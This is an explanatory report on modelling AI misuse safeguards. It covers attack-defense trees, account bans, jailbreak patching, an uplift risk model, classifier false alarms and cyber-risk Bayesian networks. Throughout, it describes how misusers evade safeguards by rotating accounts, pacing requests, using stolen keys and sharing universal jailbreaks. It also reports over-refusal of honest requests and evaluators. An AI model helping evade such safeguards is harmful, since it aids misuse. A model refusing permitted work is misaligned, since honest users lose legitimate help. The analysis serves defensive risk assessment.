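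Both players also see the result of every phase, whereas someone attacking an AI model may not even know whether an answer is correct. This difference matters to developers because a game with full information can't show the benefit of keeping attackers uncertain. Aslanyan and colleagues planned to study games with hidden information next.

### How much should the notation include?

Hermanns and colleagues replaced the tree with an attack-defense diagram, which can contain loops. According to Wideł and colleagues, these diagrams add eight kinds of node, including one that resets an event so that it can happen again and one that triggers another event. Such a diagram can represent retries directly. This added expressiveness means that no algorithm can find the best strategy in every case, so Hermanns and colleagues simulate strategies that the analyst supplies.

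Researchers disagree about whether this is worthwhile. Jensen and colleagues object that the diagrams lose the simplicity of attack-defense trees because users have to think about details such as reset nodes. But Fedorov (2025), in *Transformation of Attack-Defense Trees into 2-player Game Automata*, still considers it a significant weakness of many existing methods that their models can express too little. For AI misuse, describing the attacker separately seems the better compromise. The tree can then stay readable for the people who must check that it includes every route, while specialists adjust the description of how the attacker retries and learns.

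Multi-agent models replace the tree with a group of interacting agents, which allows for more than one attacker. The analyst can then calculate how different arrangements of agents affect the time an attack takes. In the running example, two people splitting the attempts would need about 21 illustrative hours on average instead of 42. The analyst can also start from a security requirement and calculate which values satisfy it. For instance, an attacker who cannot learn needs more than 40 hours on average only if the chance of success per attempt is below about 0.0021. This helps when nobody knows the exact chance, since the developer only has to show that it is below the limit.

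A multi-agent model is also the most natural place to represent a shared jailbreak, because one attacker's discovery could move every other attacker into a state in which a copy is available. Size is again a problem, since each added agent multiplies the number of combined states. Ten agents with three states each have 59,049 combinations, and a popular AI model may have far more than ten attackers. If the attackers are alike, the analyst can count how many are in each state instead of tracking each one, which reduces the ten-agent example to 66 combinations.

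## How can bans, identity checks and patching be represented?

A developer can ban an attacker's account after repeated failed attempts, make a new account hard to get, and patch a jailbreak once someone reports it. An analyst can attach refusal training and classifiers to the step of sending a request, because they act on each request when it arrives. A ban, however, depends on what a user has already done and affects everything the user tries next. Patches change the safeguards for every customer in response to what anyone has discovered so far.

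The time an attacker needs to evade account controls must depend on how well the other safeguards work, because a developer has far more reason to ban someone who fails hundreds of times than someone whose first request gets through. The running example instead fixes this time at an illustrative 15 hours.

### A race between success and a ban

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability q, and that each failure leads to a ban with probability b. After a ban, the attacker opens a new account and carries on. The attacker fails (1 − q)/q times on average before the first success, and a share b of those failures costs an account. The average number of accounts the attacker needs is therefore:

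```
1  +  b × (1 − q) / q
```

The 1 represents the account the attacker starts with. The table uses b = 0.05 and the failure rates from the running example, all of which are illustrative.

| Safeguards besides bans | q | Average failures | Average accounts | Chance of success before the first ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 0.10 | 9 | 1.45 | 69% |
| Refusal training and classifier, failing together | 0.02 | 49 | 3.45 | 29% |
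| Refusal training and classifier, failing independently | 0.002 | 499 | 26 | 4% |

The same ban policy is a minor obstacle in the top row and a serious one in the bottom row. Bans are more effective when the other safeguards are strong, because those safeguards cause the failed attempts that lead to bans. If there are no other safeguards, every request succeeds and no accounts are banned.

The top row may be too favorable to the developer. In the system that Clymer and colleagues describe, the classifiers log the requests they block, but the description doesn't mention logging the model's own refusals. If refusals aren't logged, b is close to zero until the developer adds a classifier.

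Identity checks determine how easily a banned attacker can return. A ban has little effect if opening a new account takes two minutes. If identity checks worked perfectly, each person would have only one account, and the last column would give that person's overall chance of success. An attacker facing the safeguards in the bottom row would then have a 96 percent chance of failing (an illustrative figure), however patient they were.

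### Putting the result back into the tree

Most identity checks fall somewhere between these extremes, so the analyst needs to estimate how long it takes to replace an account. Suppose it takes the illustrative 15 hours. With b = 0.05, each failure then adds an average of 45 minutes of account replacement to the five minutes for the attempt itself. Account controls therefore increase the time per failure from 5 minutes to 50, which multiplies the attacker's evasion time by ten, whereas the original tree only added 15 hours to it.

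The next table gives recalculated figures for the eight defense sets on this basis, including the 2 hours it takes to use the hosted model. The calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, and all the figures are illustrative.

| Defense set | Developer pays | Average failures | Hosted model, hours | Attacker pays, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Refusal training | 1 | 9 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
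| Account controls | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Classifier | 3 | 49 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Refusal training, account controls | 3 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Refusal training, classifier | 4 | 499 | 43.6 | 40 |
| Classifier, account controls | 5 | 49 | 42.8 | 40 |
| All three | 6 | 499 | 418 | 40 |

The Pareto front is now (0, 2), (1, 2.8), (3, 9.5), (4, 40). Account controls were the best use of 2 units in the original example, but here they achieve nothing by themselves. Combined with refusal training, they are better than the classifier alone. If refusal training and the classifier always fail together, the attacker needs only 6.1 illustrative hours against that pair, and the developer needs both the classifier and account controls to reach the 40-hour ceiling.

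Adding account controls to the other two safeguards raises the time for the hosted model from 43.6 to 418 illustrative hours. This is the largest effect in the table, but it doesn't appear on the front. Using 2 units on account controls would be worthwhile in a tree without the open model.

A single leaf can't hold these numbers because the cost of evading account controls depends on which other defenses are in place. The analyst can instead calculate the front for the hosted-model branch separately and give it to the bottom-up algorithm: (0, 2), (1, 2.8), (3, 9.5), (4, 43.6), (6, 418). The algorithm then treats the branch as one node and combines it with the open model as usual. This works only if the branch shares no actions with the rest of the tree, and it requires checking every defense set within the branch.

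The number of accounts an attacker needs also varies widely around the average. In the illustrative case where attackers need 26 accounts on average, half succeed within 18 and one in 25 succeeds with the first.

### Measuring bans in a separate test

Developers can measure how much bans hinder attackers without relying on fixed values of q and b. In the method from Clymer and colleagues mentioned earlier, red-teamers learn when the developer would have banned them and take a time penalty instead of losing the account. Real bans would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results more variable. The penalty still gives them a reason to avoid bans, as a real attacker would.

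The second team sets the penalty by testing the identity checks. It can't try illegal methods, so experts have to estimate how much time those methods would save. The developer needs to run this test only once for a given set of identity checks, and may be able to use existing studies instead.

This approach is much better than a fixed cost, because the penalty grows with the number of bans and the red-teamers can change their behavior after each one. Its weakness is that every ban carries the same penalty. A novice who used their own identity document for the first account may find a second far harder to get, while someone who has found a supplier of accounts may find the tenth easier than the first. The test also can't reproduce the fear of being reported to the police, which might make some people stop after one ban.

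### How quickly banned users return

Developers' reports on misuse suggest that organized attackers can replace an account very quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In May, it banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was developing the platform from subscriptions under new identities. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake political news. Anthropic also banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, which quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

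If, for illustration, a replacement account took such an operator five minutes instead of 15 hours, bans would add only 5 percent to the time lost on each failure. These operators are far better organized than the novices whom Clymer and colleagues consider, but a novice can buy access from one of them. Anthropic found a reseller whose account served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages within days. The reseller deals with the bans, and the customers share the cost. The account's history also mixes many customers' requests, which makes it harder to tell which customer is dangerous.

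Stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a model, cause a similar problem. One political hacking campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys and blended its traffic with the owners'. An identity check doesn't stop the thief if the key's owner has already passed it, and a ban cuts off the owner too.

Developers try to make it harder for banned users to return by acting against people and organizations as well as single accounts. Anthropic traces suspicious accounts to the organization behind them and looks for the habits of users it has already banned. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had banned a scam network in Cambodia and blocked its new registrations. Companies also help each other, as when a tip from OpenAI about returning users led Anthropic to a political campaign in Kenya. If such measures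 work, a user's second account is more likely to be banned than the first, so b rises with each ban instead of staying constant.

Anthropic can also require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of abuse, such as resale or access from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. An account that looks normal does not trigger this check, so in a tree the analyst should join the check and the detection that triggers it with an AND. Attackers can also get past identity checks. One criminal group in Anthropic's report did so automatically on financial and shopping sites and stored the verified accounts for later use.

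### When the ban comes too late

The formula assumes that a ban takes effect immediately. Suppose instead that staff review suspicious accounts the next morning, and that the attacker makes another 100 attempts overnight. With the illustrative q of 0.002, the chance of success on each account rises from 4 to 21 percent, and the average number of accounts the attacker needs falls from 26 to about 5.

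Real delays can be much longer. Anthropic describes a researcher in an unsupported country who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on dangerous bird flu viruses. The classifiers limited the damage by blocking this subject on the stronger models, which left the researcher with weak ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an earlier case in which a novice progressed from simple scripts to a program for generating hard-to-detect malware. Anthropic banned the account but had not confirmed that anyone used the malware.

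A ban also can't undo help that the model has already given. A consultant used Claude to build a phone surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service. The ban stopped Claude from helping with the design, but the platform still works because it runs on local computers with a local AI model. If a task needs only one answer, a ban after that answer can't prevent it. The CVSS scores in the hospital study leave out monitoring for much the same reason, which makes sense for a single request but not for a project that needs hundreds.

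### Patient attackers and people who give up

Patient attackers can make bans less likely by spacing out suspicious requests. If this lowers b from an illustrative 0.05 to 0.005, they need 3.5 accounts on average instead of 26. They can also open accounts well in advance, so that a ban causes no delay. According to Anthropic, a Russian team created its accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 but didn't begin its work on armed drones until mid-May. Some operators explicitly plan for bans. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group that used ChatGPT to edit a plan for its Facebook accounts, and the plan included creating backups.

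Bans don't erase what an attacker has learned. In the earlier illustration, an attacker's chance of success per attempt rose from 0.002 to 0.02 after 100 failures. That attacker would need about 7.5 accounts on average.

The formula also leaves out everyone who stops before succeeding. If 1,000 people each make at most ten attempts, with the illustrative q of 0.002, about 20 succeed without bans and about 16 succeed with b = 0.05 and no replacement accounts. Most of these people finish before a ban can affect them, so bans do little against a large number of casual attackers, even when they would stop most of the persistent ones.

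A developer could respond by banning people sooner, but some of them would be honest customers. If, for illustration, a classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of an honest customer's requests and each flag leads to a ban with probability 0.05, the customer has a 39 percent chance of losing the account over 1,000 requests. This is one reason to suspend and warn users before banning them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that much of the activity the company investigates, such as translating text or modifying code, could be innocent or harmful depending on the context. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns of behavior, which take time to appear, instead of judging isolated exchanges.

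### What the reports can't measure

None of these reports provides a value for b. They describe people the developers caught, and Anthropic says it selected its most notable and novel cases. Anthropic also examined a larger sample of 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but it included only cases with enough detail for a thorough assessment. Nobody knows how many similar users escaped notice. A developer could estimate b better by running test accounts that behave like attackers and recording how many attempts each one makes before a ban.

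The reports support one prediction of the tree, which is that attackers move to an easier route when one becomes too difficult. The platform for virologists used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. The Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation, so a ban by one company may remove only part of the help they get.

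Opus 4.6 and the weak models in the bird flu case are Anthropic's own models. A developer's older models should have their own branch in the tree because the developer can still add safeguards to them or withdraw them, which it can't do with an open model.

### Patching changes the tree

Two trees represent a patch more accurately than one. The first covers the period when a jailbreak works, and the second covers the period after the patch. A single tree could show the jailbreak as a counter to the classifier and the patch as a counter to the jailbreak, but the structure function does not represent time. Giving the patch the value 1 would mean that the jailbreak never worked, even for people who used it the day before the patch. Averaging the attacker's costs over both periods would also be misleading, because an attacker who can wait will act when the cost is low.

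Frequent patching also changes how an analyst should count jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is normally a clone, which the attacker has to find only once. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, patches arrive every 24 hours, and experts judge that a novice can't benefit from more than three answers a day. Suppose, for illustration, that a plan needs 30 answers and each jailbreak takes 42 hours to find. Without patches, one jailbreak is enough. If a patch ends each jailbreak after three answers, the attacker needs ten, which take 420 hours to find.

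That calculation assumes that the developer learns of every jailbreak within a day. In Clymer and colleagues' paper, the developer learns of jailbreaks from its output classifiers, the internet and its bounty program. If a jailbreak gets past the output classifier and its owner keeps it private, it never reaches the training data and remains a clone. A narrow patch may also stop one version of a jailbreak but not a close variation, in which case the next jailbreak will take much less than 42 hours to find.

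A daily patch is awkward to test because a red-teamer with a prepared list of requests could send them all before the patch runs. Clymer and colleagues therefore run the patch after 24 hours or after three answered requests, whichever comes first. To get more evidence about patching when red-teamers rarely find jailbreaks, the developer can edit one jailbreak into several variations and give each to a different tester.

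### How fast the developer has to respond

Some jailbreaks will be hard to patch quickly. For these, Clymer and colleagues propose giving the developer one month to bring risk down once an evaluation predicts that it will exceed an agreed threshold. The developer can improve the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the model. In the tree, restricting access removes the hosted-model branch, but it also severely disrupts honest customers' use of the model.

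They call the one-month period "arbitrary", but they test it with a simulation based on their uplift model, which estimates how much harm the safeguards prevent. Simulated novices start misuse attempts at random times, and at a chosen moment a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. Averaged over many runs with example values, the risk starts to climb and crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears. The delay occurs because a novice may need months of work to cause large-scale harm, even with the model's full help.

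Responding takes one of the three months, which leaves the developer two months to notice the problem. This margin depends on the example values and on three assumptions. The first is that the model behaves as if it had no safeguards once the jailbreak is available. The second is that a user's later progress depends only on their progress so far and the model they are using. The third is that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try or when they start. This last assumption is the most doubtful, since news of a working jailbreak could lead more people to try, and the risk would then cross the threshold sooner.

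Anthropic repaired Fable 5 in less than a month, but that is far too slow for some kinds of misuse. Anthropic describes criminals who, using Claude, went from first access to large-scale data theft at a software company within hours. In another attack, they turned one stolen developer credential into full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A daily patch or a ban that waits for human review would usually come too late to stop attacks like these.

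Clymer and colleagues leave fast threats as an open problem. An analyst drawing a tree for a fast threat can still count the accounts that attackers lose before their first successful request. After that point, the analyst should not count any response slower than the attack.

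## Does the defense that costs attackers most also prevent the most harm?

Raising the attacker's cost prevents harm only if it makes someone give up or fail. Suppose that 100 people want help with the prohibited task in the running example. Ninety would spend at most 10 hours, nine at most 35, and one up to 100. This limit is a person's willingness to pay. The table applies these limits to the Pareto front of the original tree, assuming that people go ahead whenever the quickest route takes no longer than their limit. All the figures are illustrative.

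| Developer pays | Best set | Attacker pays, hours | People who go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 2 | 100 |
| 1 | Refusal training | 12 | 10 |
| 2 | Account controls | 17 | 10 |
| 3 | Classifier | 32 | 10 |
| 4 | Refusal training, classifier | 40 | 1 |

Refusal training deters ninety people for 1 unit. Spending 2 or 3 units instead makes the attack up to 20 hours longer but deters nobody else, because the remaining ten people would all spend at least 35 hours on it. Only the 4-unit set deters nine of those ten. If the developer counts the people still undeterred instead of the hours an attack takes, the front shrinks to (0, 100), (1, 10) and (4, 1), where each pair gives the units spent and the number of people undeterred.

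These steps are sensitive to the illustrative guesses behind them. If the nine would spend at most 30 hours instead of 35, the classifier alone would deter them, and the fourth unit would achieve nothing.

Within a given budget, the set of defenses that costs attackers most also deters the most people, provided that everyone faces the same costs. A developer using the front may then spend the wrong amount, but can still find the set that stops the most attackers for that amount. This no longer holds when some attackers have an advantage. Suppose that the developer has 3 units to spend, and 20 of the 90 casual attackers have a copy of the universal jailbreak from the earlier example. The classifier looks best because it takes 32 hours to get past, but it takes only 3 with the jailbreak, so 30 people go ahead. Refusal training with account controls takes 27 hours, or 18 with the jailbreak,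 so only 10 go ahead, even though this set has the lower cost on the original tree (all figures illustrative).

People also differ in how much damage they would do. Linder and colleagues observe that a small fraction of cyberattacks causes a disproportionate share of the harm, and that the risk often lies with a few highly capable attackers. To illustrate again, the one person willing to spend 100 hours might do as much damage as the other 99 together. No defense in the table could then prevent more than half the harm, because that person can always use the open model, which takes 40 hours.

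### The uplift model

Clymer and colleagues calculate harm more directly. Their uplift model estimates how much expected damage a deployed AI model adds each year, compared with a world in which the developer had not deployed it. It has these inputs:

- a is the number of misuse attempts per year.
- D is the expected damage from each successful attempt.
- f(t) describes how long people persist, which is their willingness to pay.
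- p(t) is the chance that an attempt has succeeded if the person spends time t on it.

```
Risk    =  a · D · ∫ p(t) · f(t) dt

Uplift  =  risk with the safeguarded model  −  risk with no model
```

The integral is the average chance of success over attempts of every length. The count of 100 people above is a special case in which p(t) jumps from 0 to 1 at the attacker's lowest cost, so the integral is the share of people willing to spend at least that much.

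The success curve p(t) has three versions. Experts estimate p_none, for a world without the model, and use tests of the model's dangerous capabilities to estimate p_pre, for the model without safeguards. They don't estimate the third curve, p_post, for the model with safeguards. The developer gets it by delaying p_pre:

```
p_post( r/Q + E(r) )  =  p_pre( r/Q )
```

Here r is the number of harmful requests the person has had answered, Q is the number of harmful requests a person makes per day with an unprotected model, and E(r) is the total time spent evading safeguards to get r answers. Suppose, for illustration, that a novice makes 4 requests a day and that 40 answers take 30 days of evasion. The novice gets 40 answers in 10 days without safeguards and in 10 + 30 = 40 days with them. The novice's chance of success on day 40 with safeguards is therefore the same as on day 10 without them.

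E(r) comes from red-teaming. Each tester receives a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many the tester gets answered over time. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give. It then adds the time penalty for bans and combines the testers' results into one curve.

### A worked example

The next table applies the model to 100 attempts a year and assumes that evasion takes the same time for every request. An attempt against the safeguarded model then takes four times as long to get as far as one against the unprotected model. All the figures are illustrative.

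| Length of attempt | Attempts | Success with no model | Success with unprotected model | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 70 | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| 40 days | 25 | 0.4% | 12% | 1% |
| 100 days | 5 | 3% | 30% | 6% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.25 | 7.3 | 0.55 |

The safeguards cut the uplift from 7.05 successful attacks a year to 0.30. Half of the remaining uplift comes from the five most persistent people, so a safeguard that only discourages beginners would add little here.

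The shape of E(r) matters as much as its size. Suppose the attacker spends all 30 days finding one universal jailbreak, after which every request works. Forty answers still take 30 days of evasion, and a 40-day attempt still succeeds 1 percent of the time. But a 100-day attempt now has 70 days of unrestricted help. If that gives a 22 percent chance of success, the uplift is 1.10 successful attacks a year, almost four times as high. All these figures are illustrative. A tree with a single evasion time of 30 days would not distinguish the two cases.

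The paper's formula for the risk with no model contains a misprint. It uses p_pre, the curve for the unprotected model, where the text calls for p_none. Subtracting the resulting risk in the worked example would give an uplift of 0.55 − 7.3 = −6.75, as if deploying the model prevented almost seven attacks a year. Because safeguards never speed an attacker up in this calculation, the uplift could never be positive and every model would appear safe.

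### How far to trust it

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions. They concede that some are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative by choosing inputs that overstate the risk.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Nobody succeeds with less than two weeks' effort | A capable AI agent may do the work much faster |
| The number of attempts per year is fixed, and people start them evenly over time | A powerful new model could tempt more people to try |
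| Attempts are independent | Attackers share jailbreaks and results |
| The model affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | It might also make a successful attack more damaging |
| People make the same requests in the same order, with or without safeguards | They could look up the blocked answers elsewhere |
| People want a fixed number of answers a day and gain nothing from more | Someone with a working jailbreak may automate the requests |

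The fourth assumption separates this model from the simple count of 100 people, in which safeguards deter some people from starting. In the uplift model, the same people start and persist for the same time whatever the safeguards, but stronger safeguards make more of them run out of time before they succeed. Safeguards probably have both effects, so the uplift model may understate their benefit.

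The "no model" baseline, p_none, should include help from open models and competitors' products, because attackers could still use these without the developer's model. As these alternatives improve, p_none rises and the uplift from the developer's own model falls, even if more attacks succeed overall. A developer could therefore meet its risk threshold because the alternatives have become more dangerous.

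Clymer and colleagues describe theirs as a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters. They prefer an uncertain model to none, but advise caution when a safety case depends on its details. Choosing pessimistic values throughout would only partly solve the problem, because repeated false alarms from evaluations would burden companies needlessly. The method is also hard to justify when a few answers are enough to cause serious harm, or when there are too many routes to harm for any set of test requests to represent.

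The uplift model can include measures that the running example's tree cannot. For example, if a government makes power stations harder to hack, evading the safeguards takes no longer, but attempted attacks succeed less often or do less damage. The tree leaves out these effects because its root is "obtain usable help", which happens before any attack.

### The cost to honest users

So far, the developer's cost has been measured only in budget units, but a safeguard also inconveniences customers when it blocks them by mistake. A classifier scores each request or answer and blocks those that score above a threshold the developer chooses. Lowering the threshold blocks more jailbreaks but also more innocent requests.

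Misuse is rare, so even a small false-alarm rate affects many people. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 requests in a million are malicious and the classifier wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of the rest. It then blocks about 5,000 honest requests. Even if it also catches all ten malicious ones, only about one blocked request in 500 is malicious.

The next table shows three thresholds for the classifier in the running example when it is the developer's only safeguard. The middle row uses the original evasion time of 30 hours. All figures are illustrative.

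| Threshold | Honest requests blocked, per million | Attacker pays, hours | People who go ahead, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 500 | 14 | 10 |
| Medium | 5,000 | 32 | 10 |
| Strict | 50,000 | 38 | 1 |

All three settings cost the developer 3 units, so the Pareto front would keep only the strict one. But the medium setting blocks ten times as many honest requests as the loose one and deters no one extra. The strict setting deters nine more people than the loose one but blocks another 49,500 honest requests per million. If each of those blocked requests costs a customer, say, $1, the strict setting is worthwhile only if it prevents at least $49,500 more harm per million requests than the loose one.

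An analyst can add the number of honest requests blocked as a third value for each point on the front. One defense set then dominates another only if it is at least as good on all three values and better on at least one. More sets stay on the front under this rule, so someone still has to decide how many honest requests to block to deter one attacker.

Some honest requests matter far more than others. Linder and colleagues propose that developers weigh what a request could contribute to an attack against how much it could help defenders and how often legitimate users need it. They found that three leading models refused or complied with a request depending on how it was introduced, although the requested actions were identical. Refusing a defender can also cause harm. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, argues that restrictive models slow security teams in the middle of an incident, while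 their adversaries use AI without such limits. The article appeared on the blog of Cisco Talos, the research group of a company that sells security products, and doesn't establish how large this disadvantage is.

### Measured false alarms and computing costs

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the classifiers it tested increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. They also raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude's users, or about 19 more refusals.

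*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares that design, which checks requests and answers separately, with three newer ones at Anthropic. An exchange classifier reads each answer together with the request, which makes it harder to hide a harmful answer in code words. The two-stage version screens everything with a classifier that needs little compute and passes about 10 percent of traffic to a better one. The production version replaces the first classifier with a probe, a small calculation on the main model's internal activity that adds almost no compute.

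| System | Computing cost, with the earlier design as 100 | Serious jailbreaks per million test queries | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Production | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

A serious jailbreak here is one that got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Most of the newer designs' advantages are large, and they show that a better classifier can be harder to evade, cheaper to run and less annoying to customers at the same time. Setting a given classifier's threshold involves a trade-off between stopping attackers and serving honest users, but choosing between classifiers doesn't always.

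The evidence that the production version is the hardest to evade is weaker. Testers found one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 queries, but at the two-stage version's rate they would have found only 1.7 on average, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Nobody in that test found a universal jailbreak for the production version in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. Experts working outside the test program did find some for the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

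The fall in refusals from 0.38 to 0.05 percent since 2025 also overstates what the new designs achieved. In the 2026 comparison, the earlier design refused only 0.073 percent. Cunningham and colleagues set the main classifiers' thresholds so that each would refuse 0.1 percent of a public collection of chatbot conversations, and this choice may explain much of the drop. The older figure is also a share of conversations, while the newer one is a share of requests. Setting the same false-alarm rate for each classifier is still the right way to compare them for a tree, because otherwise a developer can make any of them look harder to evade by lowering its threshold.

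An average refusal rate can hide a heavy burden on one group. A rate of 0.05 percent could mean that biologists, who send an illustrative 1 percent of all requests, have 5 percent of theirs refused while everyone else has none refused. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, expecting many false alarms, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. This also let the company release the model to everyone else before it had solved the problem. It then added the classifier against a known jailbreak. Montti (2026) noted in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* that this classifier might also cause false alarms. Two months after launch, Anthropic removed most of the biology blocks.

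A classifier can block people who check whether the model is safe. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organizations couldn't fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, every prompt went to Opus 4.8.

### Bayesian networks of cyber misuse

The uplift model leaves out most of what happens after the attacker has the model's help. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025 by Murray, Quarks and colleagues, starts there. It models nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each one:

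```
Annual damage  =  attackers  ×  attempts per attacker
                  ×  chance of success  ×  damage per success
```

The first two factors together correspond to a in the uplift model. To find the chance of success, Murray and colleagues split the attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that groups attacker activity into 14 categories, such as gaining initial access. The attacker has to succeed at every step, as at an AND node, so the model multiplies the probabilities. Each probability is conditional on success at the previous step and on how well the attacker's AI performs on a benchmark. In an illustrative attack with ten steps, raising the chance of success at each step from 80 to 90 percent more than triples the overall chance, from 11 to 35 percent.

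When a step contains several techniques, Murray and colleagues combine them with AND, OR or CHOICE. CHOICE means the attacker can try only one of the techniques in each attack. Attack-defense trees use OR for this case too, as in the server example.

The inputs come mostly from judgment. Public data and an expert's review supplied the values for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. Murray and colleagues then invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate how those values would change if attackers had an AI that could solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty, and nine took part. The scenario of ransomware attacks on small businesses alone required 50 estimates from each expert, so for the other eight scenarios a language model simulated five different experts.

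In the models, AI increased the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. The estimate fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts predicted that the AI tools of the time might hinder these attackers, and their small reductions to several factors multiplied into a large reduction in damage. Their ranges were also narrower than those in the original data, which lowered the averages further. In the one scenario that human experts also estimated, they predicted much larger increases than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The results also describe the AI systems of October 2025, well before models such as Astra.

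Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using Bayesian networks to set thresholds for acceptable risk. They found that many companies base their thresholds only on benchmark results or narrow scenarios. They use phishing to show how a network could combine several kinds of evidence and update its estimates as new evidence arrives. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) also recommends combining expert judgment with test results, and warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, well-publicized failure.

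### Where the safeguards fit

Murray and colleagues considered attack trees and rejected them for three reasons: a tree of one company's network wouldn't represent the variety of networks that attackers face, data on individual networks is scarce, and experts would have to estimate too many numbers. The first two objections matter little for a tree of a developer's own safeguards, because the developer has one system, knows how it is built and can test it. The third still applies, especially if the safeguards fail together and the analyst needs a probability for every combination.

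Their models omit the safeguards around the AI model and treat every attacker as having full use of it. They justify this by noting that even leading AI models could still be jailbroken, but they suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. An attack-defense tree could supply this factor. In the running example, refusal training and the classifier raise the time for the hosted model to 42 hours. Only one person in 100 would spend that long, so the factor for this group would be 0.01 (illustrative). A state's hackers would need a separate, much higher value.

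The analyst should multiply only the damage that AI adds by the share of attackers who get access to the model. As an illustration, suppose a type of cyberattack causes $100 million of damage a year without AI and $150 million if every attacker has the model. If 20 percent get access, the estimate is $100 million + 0.2 × $50 million = $110 million. Multiplying the whole $150 million by 0.2 would give $30 million, which wrongly assumes that the safeguards also prevent most of the damage that occurs without AI. Even $110 million may be too low, since the attackers who get past the safeguards are probably more skilled than the rest.

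| Method | What it calculates | What a tree can supply | What it replaces in a tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift model | The damage a deployed model adds per year | Evasion times for safeguards that nobody has tested together | The attacker's lowest cost, with a chance of success that grows over time |
| Bayesian-network models | Yearly damage from each type of attack | The chance that each type of attacker gets the model's help | The branches of the attack, with a list of steps that must all succeed |

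The uplift model works without a tree if the developer can test every combination of safeguards it is considering. That is feasible for three safeguards but not for ten. When there are too many combinations to test, the developer could use a tree to choose a few, test those with red-teamers, and put the measured evasion times into the uplift model. It should also test some combinations off the front, because in the example with the circulating jailbreak, the combination that stopped the most people was 5 hours below the front (an illustrative figure).
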